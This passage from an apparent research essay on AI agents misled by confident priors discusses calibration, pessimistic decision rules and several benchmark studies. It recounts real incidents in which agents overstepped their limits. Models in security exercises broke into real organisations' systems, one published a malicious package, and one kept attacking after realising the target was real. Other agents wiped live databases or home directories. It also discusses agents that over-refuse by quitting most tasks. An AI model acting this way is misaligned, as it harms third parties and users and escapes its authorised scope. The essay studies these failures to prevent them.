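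Reserving some probability for unknown losses does not by itself show which action is safest. If the agent adds the same 0.1% chance of an unknown loss of 1,000 to every option, each option becomes worse by 1 and their order does not change. Leaving the files alone might also cause an unknown harm, for example if the disk fills up. To choose, the agent needs a reason to think one option is more exposed to surprises than another, for example because it is irreversible, affects more files or differs more from anything done before.

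Before Castle Bravo, Ogle had a specific reason to move the aircraft further away, because he knew the yield might exceed the forecast and a larger explosion would be dangerous at a greater distance. A general suspicion about the fallout would have been harder to act on. It could have justified evacuating Rongelap in advance, postponing the test or exploding the bomb on a barge in deeper water, which would have put less coral into the cloud. The task force used barges for four of the six tests in the series, partly to reduce local fallout, but it put Bravo on land because the scientists wanted extensive measurements.

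## Familiar-looking environments whose consequences differ

An environment can look like thousands of others an agent has read about, even though one of the available actions has a different effect there. The planners of Castle Bravo knew they were testing something new, but an agent in such an environment gets no such warning. For example, a `tmp` directory might hold payroll files. In another case, junctions that looked like ordinary folders led Claude Code from an old test copy to 48,218 live files.

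### Input shift and outcome shift

Let x be what an agent observes, a the action it takes and y the outcome. From past data, the agent learns how often to expect each observation, P(x), and what tends to follow an action after that observation, P(y | x, a). An input shift, which statisticians usually call covariate shift, changes only P(x). An outcome shift, usually called concept shift, changes only P(y | x, a).

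A server whose directories all have Swedish names is an input shift for an agent that has mostly seen English ones. The names are unfamiliar, but deleting a file has the same effect as it would anywhere else. A server where employees keep payroll files in `tmp` is an outcome shift, because the directory looks normal but deleting it would destroy the payroll files.

Developers sometimes guard against unfamiliar conditions with a program that detects unusual inputs. It computes a score s(x), which is high when the training data contain little that resembles x, and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold τ. The alarm rate is the sum of P(x) over every x with s(x) > τ. That sum does not depend on the outcome y, so an outcome shift leaves the alarm rate unchanged. If the detector flags 5% of ordinary `tmp` directories, it will also flag about 5% of those that hold payroll files and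 miss the other 95%, provided they look the same from outside.

The same delete command can have different consequences on different servers because of a condition z that the agent has not observed, such as whether the directory holds the only copy of something. The probability of outcome y given observation x and action a, P(y | x, a), is the sum of P(z | x) × P(y | x, a, z) over the possible values of z. The second factor is the same on every server, since deleting an only copy always destroys it. The first factor can differ greatly. Perhaps one `tmp` directory in 10,000 at other companies holds anything valuable, but one in two does at this company.

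Further observation can therefore sometimes expose an outcome shift. Once the agent opens a few files, x includes a list of salaries, which is unusual in a `tmp` directory, so a detector could then flag it. If no safe observation would reveal a difference, the agent is in the same position as with the two identical servers, where no policy does well.

### Is a familiar appearance worse than a strange one?

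Someone who finds an unlabelled bottle of liquid in a garage will probably not drink from it. But if a neighbour has stored weedkiller in a lemonade bottle, the label removes the doubt that would have protected them. Similarly, an agent misled by a familiar-looking environment lacks the doubt that would have made it cautious.

This argument assumes that strangeness makes people or agents careful. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, provide some evidence about people, though they were studying how prior knowledge speeds up learning. They built a computer game in which the player climbs ladders, collects a key and takes it to a door. Touching an enemy, jumping on spikes or falling below the lowest platform kills the player's character and restarts the game. They also made altered versions and recruited 120 people through an online marketplace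 to play each one. Each person played only once, and knew the controls but not the goal.

| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Plain coloured blocks replace objects and ladders | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Misleading pictures replace objects and ladders | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Blocks replace objects, with decoy blocks everywhere else | 7.7 | 20.2 |
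| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| The same, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Ladders look normal but need a different sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| All these visual cues hidden at once | 20 | 40 |

In the version with misleading pictures, the enemy looked like a coin and the spikes looked like ice cream. The ladder looked like fire, and the key and door looked like spikes and enemies. The rules and the shortest route were the same as in the original. But for a player who expects ice cream to be harmless, this version is an outcome shift, because a familiar sight now has a different consequence. Whether a change is an input shift or an outcome shift therefore depends on which observations the player already has expectations about.

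Players did worse with the misleading pictures than with the plain blocks, which supports the argument about the lemonade bottle. The difference in time was statistically significant, but Dubey and colleagues report no significance test for the difference in deaths. Some of the extra time may have come from needless caution, since a player who mistakes the door for an enemy will avoid it.

The rest of the table supports the argument less. The ladder version looked normal but changed what an action did, and it caused fewer deaths than any version that looked strange. Reversing the arrow keys, which also left the picture unchanged, raised the average time only to about three minutes. These versions changed less of the game than the others, so they don't show that familiar appearances are safer. But a strange appearance clearly did not protect players, who moved almost at random and died 40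 times on average when all the cues were missing. So many gave up that the researchers had to raise the payment from $1 to $2.25, and the averages may understate how hard the game was.

Players had little reason to be careful. They lost only some time when they died, they were meant to finish as quickly as possible, and they could often find out what a block did only by touching it. Strangeness is more likely to help when the agent has something to lose and a safe way to investigate.

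A smaller experiment in the same paper shows how a familiar sight can cut exploration short. Thirty people played a game with a robot, a princess and rewards hidden in the empty space. They assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

These results provide little direct evidence about language models, because the paper's comparison agent learned by reinforcement from scratch. In a simpler version of the game, it needed about four million actions whether or not the pictures were informative, whereas people needed about 3,000 with informative pictures and 6,500 without. Hiding cues mostly didn't affect the agent because it started with no expectations about keys or ladders. A pretrained model does have such expectations, so it probably depends on familiar cues, as the human players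 did. The experiment can't show whether such a model would recover from misleading cues as quickly as people did, or be more careful if a death were permanent. Altered household and tool benchmarks test models more directly.

### Real systems taken for simulated ones

Developers test their models' hacking skills with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine on a closed network and retrieve hidden information. This harms nobody, but the same actions against a company's network are a real intrusion. The exercises imitate real systems, so the model may see much the same thing in both cases.

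In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and data. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six in which Claude models gained access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the exercises. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth incident, from January, which the first search had missed.

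Claude Mythos 5 considered publishing a malicious software package in the public registry that Python programmers use. It first reasoned, correctly, that on the real internet this would be an attack, "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". But it then concluded that the internet it could see was simulated, because the computers gave the year as 2026 and it did not recognise the certificate authorities (organisations that vouch for the identity of websites), although they were genuine. It published the package and never reconsidered, even when automated scanners began installing it, because it took them for scripted characters in the exercise. The package ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.

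Here strangeness made Mythos 5 less careful, the opposite of what the garage example would suggest. An odd detail makes an agent careful only if it points to a dangerous explanation, and Mythos 5 already had a harmless one. The date was also very poor evidence for that explanation. People use models after their training ends, so a real computer should show a date later than anything the model remembers.

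Even good evidence of a simulation might not have been enough to justify skipping the check. Suppose a model starts with odds of 99 to 1 that its surroundings are simulated, then sees a detail five times as likely in a simulation as in reality. The odds become 495 to 1, which leaves about a 0.2% chance that the surroundings are real. In the earlier server example, checking was worthwhile when that chance was above 0.01%, so with the same stakes the model would still have good reason to check first.

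In an exercise given to Claude Opus 4.7, the fictional company had the same name as a real website's domain. Over four runs, the model failed to reach the simulated target, found the real company and assumed that this was the target. It reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Its written reasoning shows that in every run it eventually realised the system was real, but it did not stop. In two of the runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Anthropic gives this as a general explanation for why models continued, but its detailed account does not mention such reasoning in the other two runs.

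The January incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, points to the same confusion. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, the model accidentally made its task impossible, tried eight times to quit but had no way to, and then attacked a stranger's machine that it thought was part of the exercise. It considered that the machine might belong to an unrelated third party in only 1% of its reasoning blocks. When Anthropic questioned the model later, it called the machine a target built for the exercise 79% of the time, and a real machine that was still part of the exercise 21% of the time. Like the PocketOS agent's confession, these answers came after the event, so they are weaker evidence than the 1% figure, which comes from the run itself.

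A model in such an exercise has to distinguish at least three possibilities: the machine may be simulated, it may be real and belong to someone who has agreed to the test, or it may be real and belong to someone who hasn't. Live customer data shows that a machine is real but not whether its owner has agreed. A model that checks only whether the machine is real can therefore get that right and still attack it without the owner's consent.

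In Anthropic's July account, the only model that stopped was an internal research model that found evidence about a machine's ownership. For most of its run, it had treated the real machines it reached as simulated. After breaking into one, it noticed that the machine was in a cloud account unconnected to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and ended the attack.

Google's model also stopped, but only after it had broken in. In September, Google confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May during exercises run by Irregular (Sabin, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, 2026). The fictional targets again shared names with real companies. Heather Adkins, a Google security executive, said the model believed the websites were part of its test (ETV Bharat, *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test*, 2026).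 She also said that "in all three of these instances, the model stopped" (Financial Express, *How Google Gemini hacked 3 companies during AI safety tests*), which Google gave as its reason for not disclosing the incidents earlier. Stopping limited the harm but could not prevent it, because the model learned what the systems were only by breaking into them.

Meta confirmed a similar case in August. According to the company's statement in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), a misconfiguration by Irregular gave one of Meta's models internet access, and the model exploited a third party's service. Meta would not tell NPR (2026) more about what the model did, so the public doesn't know how the model interpreted its environment.

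Anthropic considers its first three incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. It argues that a realistic target is not clear evidence of a real one, because such exercises commonly include realistic details. This is a fair defence of the models' first assumptions, but a poor defence of what Opus 4.7 did once it knew they were wrong. Anthropic also says that Mythos 5's conduct fell short regardless of what the model believed. The company has an interest in the more favourable reading, and the evidence about the models' beliefs comes from its own review. It has hired METR, an independent evaluation organisation, for an investigation initially lasting eight weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*.

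The central false belief in these cases, that the network was closed, came from the prompt rather than pretraining. No training text could have revealed that this network was open. Pretraining probably supplied the ideas about certificates and dates that Mythos 5 used to defend the belief.

### A production database in the place of a test one

Agents can also confuse real and disposable systems without anyone telling them they are in a simulation. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) records that on 28 July, Claude Opus 5 was repairing the database of a developer's personal website. The developer had given it access to the live database. The agent ran a command from the database tool Prisma that compares two versions of a database's structure. This command needs a "shadow database", a scratch copy that Prisma empties and rebuilds. The agent gave the live database's address as the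 shadow database's address, and Prisma cleared all 22 tables.

Antipov (2026), in the Russian news report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, writes that the losses included nearly 130 entries about software tools, as well as user accounts and reviews. Prisma rebuilt the database's structure from an outdated set of files, so two tables that the files did not describe disappeared entirely. The developer recovered or recreated most of the content. Both reports are based on the developer's own Reddit post, so the incident database marks the incident as "reportedly".

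Antipov writes that the agent mistook production for a temporary environment, which would resemble the PocketOS agent's apparent belief that its deletion would stay within staging. The known facts also fit two other explanations. The agent may have known that the database was live but not that Prisma empties any database it is given as a shadow database, or it may have put the wrong address in the command. A clearer label on the database would help an agent that mistook the environment, and Prisma's documentation would help one that misunderstood the command, but neither would reliably prevent an agent from entering the wrong address. A login with read-only access to the live database would have prevented the loss in all three cases.

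OpenAI has described a similar accident with its own agent. Willison (2026) quotes the company's Thibault Sottiaux on a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. Most often, the user had turned off the protections that confine the agent, and the model tried to redefine `$HOME`, which normally refers to the user's home directory, to point to a temporary directory. It then deleted the real home directory by mistake. The command would have been harmless if `$HOME` had pointed to the temporary directory.

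### The cost of suspecting everything

An agent could avoid many of these accidents by treating every familiar system as a possible trap, but it would get very little done, as happened with GPT-5.5 on the risky-looking permitted tasks in *AgentBoundary*. In the video game, players lost far less time and far fewer lives when the pictures were misleading than when all the visual cues were removed. In the misleading version, platforms still looked like platforms, and things that looked alike still behaved alike. An agent that distrusted everything it recognised would lose that useful knowledge along with the false expectations.

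Checks also add up. Suppose a task is worth 1 and takes 200 actions, five of which would be hard to undo, and each check subtracts 0.1 from the task's value. Checking every action would subtract 20, far more than the task is worth, while checking only those five would subtract 0.5. Pretraining can help identify such actions, because a model can learn from it that deleting, publishing and sending are generally hard to reverse, even if it has no information about a particular server.

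This kind of selection can miss a dangerous action that looks routine. The Prisma command in the July case was called `migrate diff`, and programmers usually use "diff" for a harmless comparison. A rule requiring checks only for commands containing "delete" or "drop" would have missed it. Asking a person to approve every command doesn't fully solve the problem either. Grigorev let through the command that destroyed his course platform, and someone who has to approve 200 commands will probably read each one less closely than he did.

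Making an agent more suspicious can also make it less safe, depending on what it suspects. Mythos 5 suspected that the internet was fake, and training a model to look out for staged situations could make this mistake more common. A safer rule is to treat a system as real whenever the action would do serious harm if it were. This may spoil an exercise if the system is simulated, but treating a real system as a simulation can harm people who never agreed to take part.

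However, applying this rule to every capture-the-flag exercise would defeat the purpose of the test, because developers would not learn what a model can do if it refused to attack anything realistic. Anthropic thinks its models would probably not have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly explained which systems were in scope. Given a list of those systems, a model can work freely on them and needs to stop and ask only about others. The list would have to identify machines by something more specific than a company's name, since several of the real victims shared a name with the fictional target. The list could also be wrong, as the statement about internet access was, so someone would still have to test the network connection before the exercise.

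## How a confident prior suppresses the uncertainty that caution relies on

Designers usually make an agent cautious by having it proceed when it is fairly sure that an action is safe, and ask, check or stop when it isn't. This protects against a danger only if the agent has some doubt that the dangerous action is safe.

### Asking when the risk is too high

Under the simplest such rule, the agent estimates the chance of harm or its own uncertainty, and asks or abstains if the estimate exceeds a threshold. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026) argues that the right response also depends on whether the agent can undo the action and whether another observation would settle the question.

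*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) proposes a design for running many agents. The system calculates an action's risk by multiplying the probability of harm, its severity and the number of people or assets exposed to it. It combines this risk with the agent's overall confidence, the action's reversibility, the agent's authority and the applicable policy to choose a response, such as proceeding, proceeding with a warning or trying again.

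When an agent calculates risk by multiplying probability by severity, an error in the probability changes the result by the same factor. If the agent puts the chance of harm at 0.001% when it is really 1%, it will calculate a thousandth of the true risk, even if it judges the severity correctly.

Designers could instead require approval for every irreversible action, however confident the agent is. But the agent, or a program supervising it, would still have to recognise those actions, and the `migrate diff` command did not look irreversible.

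A limit on the risk of each step can miss a risk that builds up over a run. If each of 50 steps has an independent 1% chance of going wrong, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%, yet an agent that asks only when a step's risk exceeds 2% would never ask. If all the errors would come from one shared assumption, the overall chance could be as low as 1%, even though the figures for each step are the same. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) uses a counterexample to show that good calibration at each step does not guarantee good calibration for the whole run. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) describes how this can happen when an agent makes an unverified assumption at its second step and later steps build on it until the agent is working from a chain of guesses.

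### Planning for the worst plausible case

An agent can also plan for the worst case it considers plausible. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an idealised agent that does this. It has a set of world-models, which are complete hypotheses about how the environment responds to actions, and it updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. At each step it does the following:

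1. It ranks the world-models from most to least probable.
2. It takes models from the top of the list until their probabilities add up to more than a fixed share β, such as 0.95.
3. It works out how much reward each possible plan would bring under the least favourable of these models.
4. It follows the plan whose worst case is best.

Suppose the agent has two models of a server. In one, a directory is disposable and deleting it is worth 1. In the other, the directory is the only copy of something important and deleting it is worth 0. Leaving it alone is worth 0.9 in both. If the agent gives the disposable model a probability of 90%, that is below β = 0.95, so it also considers the other model. The worst case for deleting is then 0, and the agent leaves the directory alone. If it gives the disposable model 99%, that is above β, so it considers only that model. The worst case for deleting is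 then 1, which is better than 0.9, so the agent deletes the directory.

With two models, the agent ignores the dangerous one whenever its probability is below 1 − β. With more models, the combined probability of those it ignores is always below 1 − β. A higher β makes the agent more careful, but for any β below 1, the agent will still ignore the danger if it is confident enough.

Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, not be the one to cause an event that has never happened before, even if its designers can't specify which events worry them. However, the proof assumes that the agent's set of models includes the true one, and the level of pessimism required, β, depends on the agent's initial beliefs.

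The β an agent needs depends on how much probability it initially gives the true model. By a standard result about Bayes' rule, if the true model starts with probability w, the chance that its probability ever falls below δw is at most δ. Setting β to 1 − δw therefore keeps the true model under consideration with probability at least 1 − δ. For δ = 0.01, an agent that starts with 10% on the true model needs a β of 0.999, while one that starts with 0.001% needs 0.9999999. To choose β, the designers would have to know how little probability the agent might give the true model, and they could not just make β as high as possible. Cohen and Hutter cite experiments by Gaskett (2003) in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

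The agent can also let a mentor (a person or a trusted system) choose an action, but it uses the same beliefs to decide when to do so. It draws a model of the environment and a model of the mentor at random according to their probabilities, and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. It defers if this estimate exceeds the worst-case value of acting on its own by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero. In the 99% example, the worst-case value is 1, the highest possible, so the agent never defers.

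### The same estimate can be easy or hard to change

How quickly an agent learns from an accident depends on how many past cases its prior belief is equivalent to. Suppose an agent asks before acting whenever it estimates the chance of harm at more than 2%. If its prior is equivalent to nine safe cases and one harmful one, it estimates the chance at 10% and asks. If its prior is equivalent to 99 safe cases and one harmful one, it estimates the chance at 1% and acts. After one accident, the second agent counts two harmful cases out of 101, or 1.98%. This is still under the limit, so it will do the same thing again.

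An agent whose prior belief is worth a harmful and b safe cases estimates the probability of harm as a/(a + b), which rises to (a + 1)/(a + b + 1) after one disaster. Statisticians call such a belief a beta prior. The cases need not have been observed, and a and b need not be whole numbers, since they only measure how strongly the agent holds the belief.

| Safe and harmful cases the belief is worth | Estimated chance of harm | Standard deviation of the estimate | Estimate after one disaster | Disasters before the agent asks |
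|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 1 | 10% | 9.0 points | 18.2% | 0 |
| 9.9 and 0.1 | 1% | 3.0 points | 10.0% | 1 |
| 99 and 1 | 1% | 1.0 point | 1.98% | 2 |
| 990 and 10 | 1% | 0.3 points | 1.10% | 11 |

The last three agents all estimate the chance of harm at 1%, but they differ in epistemic uncertainty, which is the uncertainty that more information would reduce. The standard deviation measures it here. If agents also had to ask whenever their standard deviation exceeded two percentage points, the agent whose belief is worth 9.9 safe cases and 0.1 harmful ones would ask. The agents with stronger beliefs would not, even though those beliefs are the hardest to correct.

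Pretraining could produce much stronger beliefs than these. In the earlier example, an agent had read about 100,000 `tmp` directories, only one of which held anything important. If it gave each of those the same weight as a directory on the server it was working on, it would need 2,040 disasters before its estimate of the risk passed 2%.

### Separating one system from systems in general

After losing payroll files on one server, that agent mistakenly treats the loss as one more data point about servers in general, rather than as evidence about that server specifically.

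The agent can avoid this by estimating how common such systems are separately from how this system behaves. Suppose that deleting a certain kind of directory is always ruinous on 1% of servers and always harmless on the rest. Before acting, the agent gives a 1% chance that its server is one of the ruinous ones. If a deletion then causes a disaster, that chance becomes (0.01 × 1) / (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0) = 100%, so the agent knows that deleting such directories on this server will always be ruinous, provided nothing there changes. If its belief about servers in general was worth 99 safe cases and one harmful one before the disaster, its initial estimate for the next server would be 2/101.

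The agent still learns a lot when the outcomes are less certain. If a deletion does harm half the time on a ruinous server and once in 1,000 times on an ordinary one, a single harmful deletion raises the agent's estimate of the chance that the server is ruinous from 1% to about 83%.

However, this repair does not prevent the first disaster. The agent starts with an estimate of 1%, below its limit of 2%, so it acts. Its designers have accepted that risk if the estimate is accurate for the servers it works on. But the agent will delete just as readily if deletion would be ruinous for half of this company's servers, because it has no evidence yet that the company is unusual.

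A language model doesn't keep counts like these, so the arithmetic shows what would follow from such beliefs, not how real agents update theirs. Experiments are needed to test whether real agents are overconfident and whether they respond to what they see.

### How confident coding agents are

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to predict whether they would succeed on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark in which agents modify real software projects. For each task, one agent wrote a patch (a set of changes to the code), and a second agent running the same model estimated the chance that the patch was correct. The second agent could read the project's files but not run the tests.

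| Model | Average predicted success after the work | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

A threshold on these predictions would have let most of the failures through, because in this standard review 72% of the predictions about failed patches put the chance of passing at 70% or higher. A second opinion from another company's model would not have helped much. When the researchers asked for predictions before any work began, the three models agreed on whether the patch would pass in 87% of cases, but they were right in only 13% of those cases.

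Seeing a plausible solution may have made the agents more confident without making them better informed. In one task, an agent that had not seen a patch estimated a 45% chance of success because the fix needed an exact setting name that it could not look up. The reviewing agent saw a reasonable-looking patch and estimated 82%, but the patch failed. Across all three models, predictions made beforehand separated successes from failures slightly better than the reviews did, although the differences were within the margin of error.

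Confidence often fell during the work, but the drop was mostly no help in telling failures from successes. It fell on 71% of the tasks for GPT-5.2-Codex and 97% for Claude Opus 4.5, by similar amounts whether or not the patch succeeded, so an agent that stopped whenever its confidence fell would have abandoned good attempts along with bad ones. Three-quarters of the way through, Claude's average predicted success rate was 17%, below its actual rate of 27%.

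These figures measure task success, not harm. A failed patch usually just fails a test, and an agent could be too optimistic about its patches while judging the effects of a deletion accurately. The tasks were also difficult, so a model that expected them to be like ordinary repairs would overestimate its chances. Newer models may do better. Still, the results are a reason to doubt a safety rule that relies on an agent's stated confidence.

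Lin and colleagues found a similar weakness in runs of up to 50 steps by four models. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over whole runs also hid overconfidence in later steps, when an agent may already have made changes that are hard to undo.

### Evidence that agents see but do not use

An agent can correct a false belief only if it pays attention to evidence against it. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) placed complete solutions in the test environments of three benchmarks to test whether agents use information they weren't looking for. In Terminal-Bench (general command-line tasks) and SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), the solution was a file called `solution.sh` in the agent's working directory. In AppWorld (everyday tasks such as email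 and calendars), it was a command described as providing "the complete solution to this task".

| Benchmark | Runs in which the agent saw the solution | Runs in which it opened or used it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | over 90% | under 7% |

The ranges cover OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7, and a version of Cohere's Command A Reasoning with additional training. In AppWorld, gpt-oss-120b saw the command's description in 97.5% of runs but called it in only 0.5%. Poor exploration, which other tests measure, can't explain this, because the agents had already found the information.

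The agents' avoidance of the solution does not seem to come from suspecting a trap or not wanting to cheat. Engländer and colleagues used another language model to check the agents' reasoning in runs where they saw the solution and left it alone, and found no case of suspicion. In at least 96% of these runs on SWE-bench Verified, the reasoning did not mention the solution. Training could still have discouraged the agents from opening such files without this appearing in their reasoning, but on Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used the solution about as often when it was in a file called `README.md`.

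Three things changed how often agents used what they found:

- **Tools.** When agents had a dedicated file-editing tool as well as the command line, they solved more tasks but made less use of the solutions they had seen. For gpt-oss-120b, in one of the two agent programs tested, use fell from 16.0% of runs to 8.4%.
- **Reasoning budget.** Raising gpt-oss-120b's reasoning setting from low to high increased use from 11% to 37% on Terminal-Bench and from 0.8% to 17.4% on SWE-bench Verified. On AppWorld it stayed close to zero.
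- **Narrow fine-tuning.** Command A Reasoning solved 44.2% of the AppWorld tasks after additional training on AppWorld, against 34.5% after training on a broader range of command-line tasks. But it used the solution in only 3.7% of runs, against 6.3%.

Adding the editing tool improved performance but made the agent less curious. This complicates the researchers' claim that more curious agents also do better on the original benchmarks, which was true of the prompts they compared. Developers who look only at task success would have good reason to add the tool, and might not notice that the agent now overlooks more of what it sees.

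The editing tool also reduced curiosity in a model whose additional training had never included the tool. Engländer and colleagues take this as a sign that the habit comes from pretraining, but it could also come from the training Cohere gave the model before the experiment. Either way, the model had learned a usual way of working and kept to it despite information that should have changed its plan. Something similar may have happened with Grigorev's agent, which unpacked the old Terraform folder itself and still ran the command that destroyed his course platform.

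Prompting helped only partly. An instruction to explore first and investigate every file it found raised gpt-oss-120b's use of the solutions on Terminal-Bench from 23% to 37%. Use rose to 53% when the researchers added a message asking the agent, as soon as it discovered a solution, to consider whether anything it had seen was relevant. Use reached 95% when the task told the agent to find and run the solution file, so the model could use the solutions. Three attempts to train this kind of curiosity into a model did not work.

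The experiment used helpful surprises, so it doesn't measure how often agents overlook warnings. Post-training might teach a model to heed "do not touch, no backup" even if it ignores a file of solutions. But the solutions were deliberately obvious, and many real signs of danger are less obvious, such as a list of salaries in a `tmp` directory with nothing to explain why it matters.

### Training confidence on outcomes

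Developers can try to correct overconfidence by training an agent on how its attempts turned out. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, state at each step how confident it was that the whole attempt would succeed. The reward was based on the Brier score, 1 − (c − Y)², where c is the stated confidence and Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average reward is highest when the stated confidence matches the true chance of success. If that chance is 20%, the model earns 0.84 on average by stating 20%, 0.75 by stating 50%, and 0.35 by stating 90%.

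In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, training reduced the calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and actual success) from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward. However, a model can achieve much of this reduction just by learning that it usually fails. Successful attempts accounted for only 5.7% of all steps, and the model's average confidence fell from 47.5% to between 8% and 16%.

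The model also learned something more useful. Among the tenth of early steps where it was most confident, 49% belonged to successful attempts before training and 56–66% did afterwards. Hathidara traces this to the model recognising sooner which tasks it would fail. In ALFWorld, it did not get better at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. In TextWorld, a similar simulation, it improved somewhat at this, but only early in each attempt.

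A separate program can also estimate confidence without relying on what the agent says about itself. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, trained a simple statistical model on 48 features of an agent's run, such as the number of steps and how the probabilities of its generated words changed. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, their program had a calibration error of 0.031, compared with 0.656 for the agent's stated confidence. But it ranked right answers above wrong ones only slightly more often, 64% of the time compared with 61% for stated confidence and 50% for guessing. The gain was larger on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, where the figure rose from 59% to 71%.

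This approach works when an agent's mistakes come with signs of uncertainty. An agent that misreads a directory's name may generate its words as confidently as one that reads the name correctly, which would leave the program little to detect. Zhang and colleagues' method also predicts success rather than harm, and it needs labelled records of past runs.

Labels are harder to get for rare disasters than for household puzzles. Hathidara's model could fail thousands of times in a simulation without breaking anything. An agent can learn from outcomes that deleting a certain directory is ruinous only if it has the accident itself, has a record of someone else's, or trains in a simulation that reproduces one. If the simulation contains only harmless `tmp` directories, outcome training will reward the agent for being certain that they are harmless, just as the car that practised without ambulances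 learned to keep driving.

### Looking for faults

Changing the instructions for a review can reduce an agent's overconfidence. When Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewing agent to search for bugs instead of judging whether a patch was correct, its average overconfidence fell by 13 to 15 percentage points. The share of failed patches that were given a 70% or higher chance of success fell from 72% to 45%. The predictions were still far too optimistic, with GPT-5.2-Codex predicting a success rate of about 61% when the actual rate was 35%.

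For that model, the new wording lowered every estimate, by 11 points for good patches and 12 for bad ones. A simple numerical correction to the original predictions would have calibrated them better than the new wording did. For Gemini and Claude, the estimates fell more for bad patches than for good ones (18 points against 5 for Gemini, and 16 against 8 for Claude). This suggests that the reviewers were finding real problems, but with so few tasks the difference could be due to chance.

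The instruction to find faults can lead an agent to evidence it would otherwise miss. In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave an 85% chance of success to a one-line patch that added a field to a list. The fault-finding reviewer traced the data further, saw that another part of the program would still omit the field, and gave the patch a 25% chance. The patch failed. Fault-finding took nearly twice as many steps and cost $0.52 per task instead of $0.23, a small increase if it prevents the loss of a database.

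The reviewer also needs access to the relevant facts before an irreversible action. If it reads only the proposed deletion and the directory's name, it may make the same mistake as the first agent.

### Permission to stop

Some agents have doubts but carry on anyway. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested whether telling agents they could quit would help. They ran 12 models on 144 risky scenarios in ToolEmu, the simulated environment that Tang and colleagues also used, with three kinds of prompt. The first did not mention quitting, and the second said the agent could quit whenever it wanted. The third told the agent it must quit if it couldn't rule out harm from any available action, or lacked the information or knowledge to judge the risk. It was not to quit if it could first learn more through safe actions.

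On a scale from 0 to 3, the bare option to quit raised the average safety score by 0.17, while the explicit instructions raised it by 0.39. Helpfulness fell by only 0.03 with the explicit instructions. The effect varied greatly between models. Claude 4 Sonnet raised its safety score from 1.02 to 2.23 but quit 72% of the tasks. GPT-5 went from 1.80 to 2.13 while quitting only 12% of tasks. Llama 3.1 8B hardly ever quit, and its score fell slightly.

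The experiment probably understates how much the instructions reduce helpfulness. Under the scoring guide, an agent that recognised a risk and quit to ask for clarification got full marks for safety, and completing a task recklessly counted as unhelpful. Every scenario was designed to contain a risk, so the experiment can't show how often the same instructions would make an agent abandon ordinary work.

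The gap between the two quitting prompts suggests that many agents could recognise a reason to stop but needed an instruction to act on it. In an example from Bonagiri and colleagues, a user wants to send all their Bitcoin to the address saved in a note, but the note contains two addresses. Under the ordinary prompt, the agent assumes the first is the right one. With only the option to quit, it notices the ambiguity but still sends the money to the first address. With the explicit instructions, it recognises that the transfer is irreversible and asks the user which address to use.

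These instructions still leave the agent to judge whether it knows enough. In the example, the second address gives it a visible reason for doubt. If the note contained only one address, which the user no longer controlled, the agent could follow every quitting instruction and still send the money there.

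## Tests on post-cutoff, altered and unfamiliar environments

To test how an agent behaves when its pretrained prior is missing or wrong, researchers need an environment that the model could not have learned from its training text. They can use material that appeared after the training cutoff, change something in an environment that the text covers, or remove the names that identify things in it.

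### Three ways around what a model already knows

Post-cutoff tests use new material, such as the latest version of a programming library. They isolate missing and outdated facts, and they are realistic because researchers don't have to invent the changes. Their main weakness is that researchers rarely know exactly where a model's knowledge ends. Developers may publish a date, but Pęzik and colleagues found that knowledge can become sparse long before it. New material is also not always surprising, since a model can sometimes work out what it needs from the rest of the task, as GPT-5.6-luna did with a new version of SQLite. These tests also stop being post-cutoff for models trained on more recent text. A library change from 2024 was new to many of the models that Ashik and colleagues tested, but not to a model trained on text up to January 2026.

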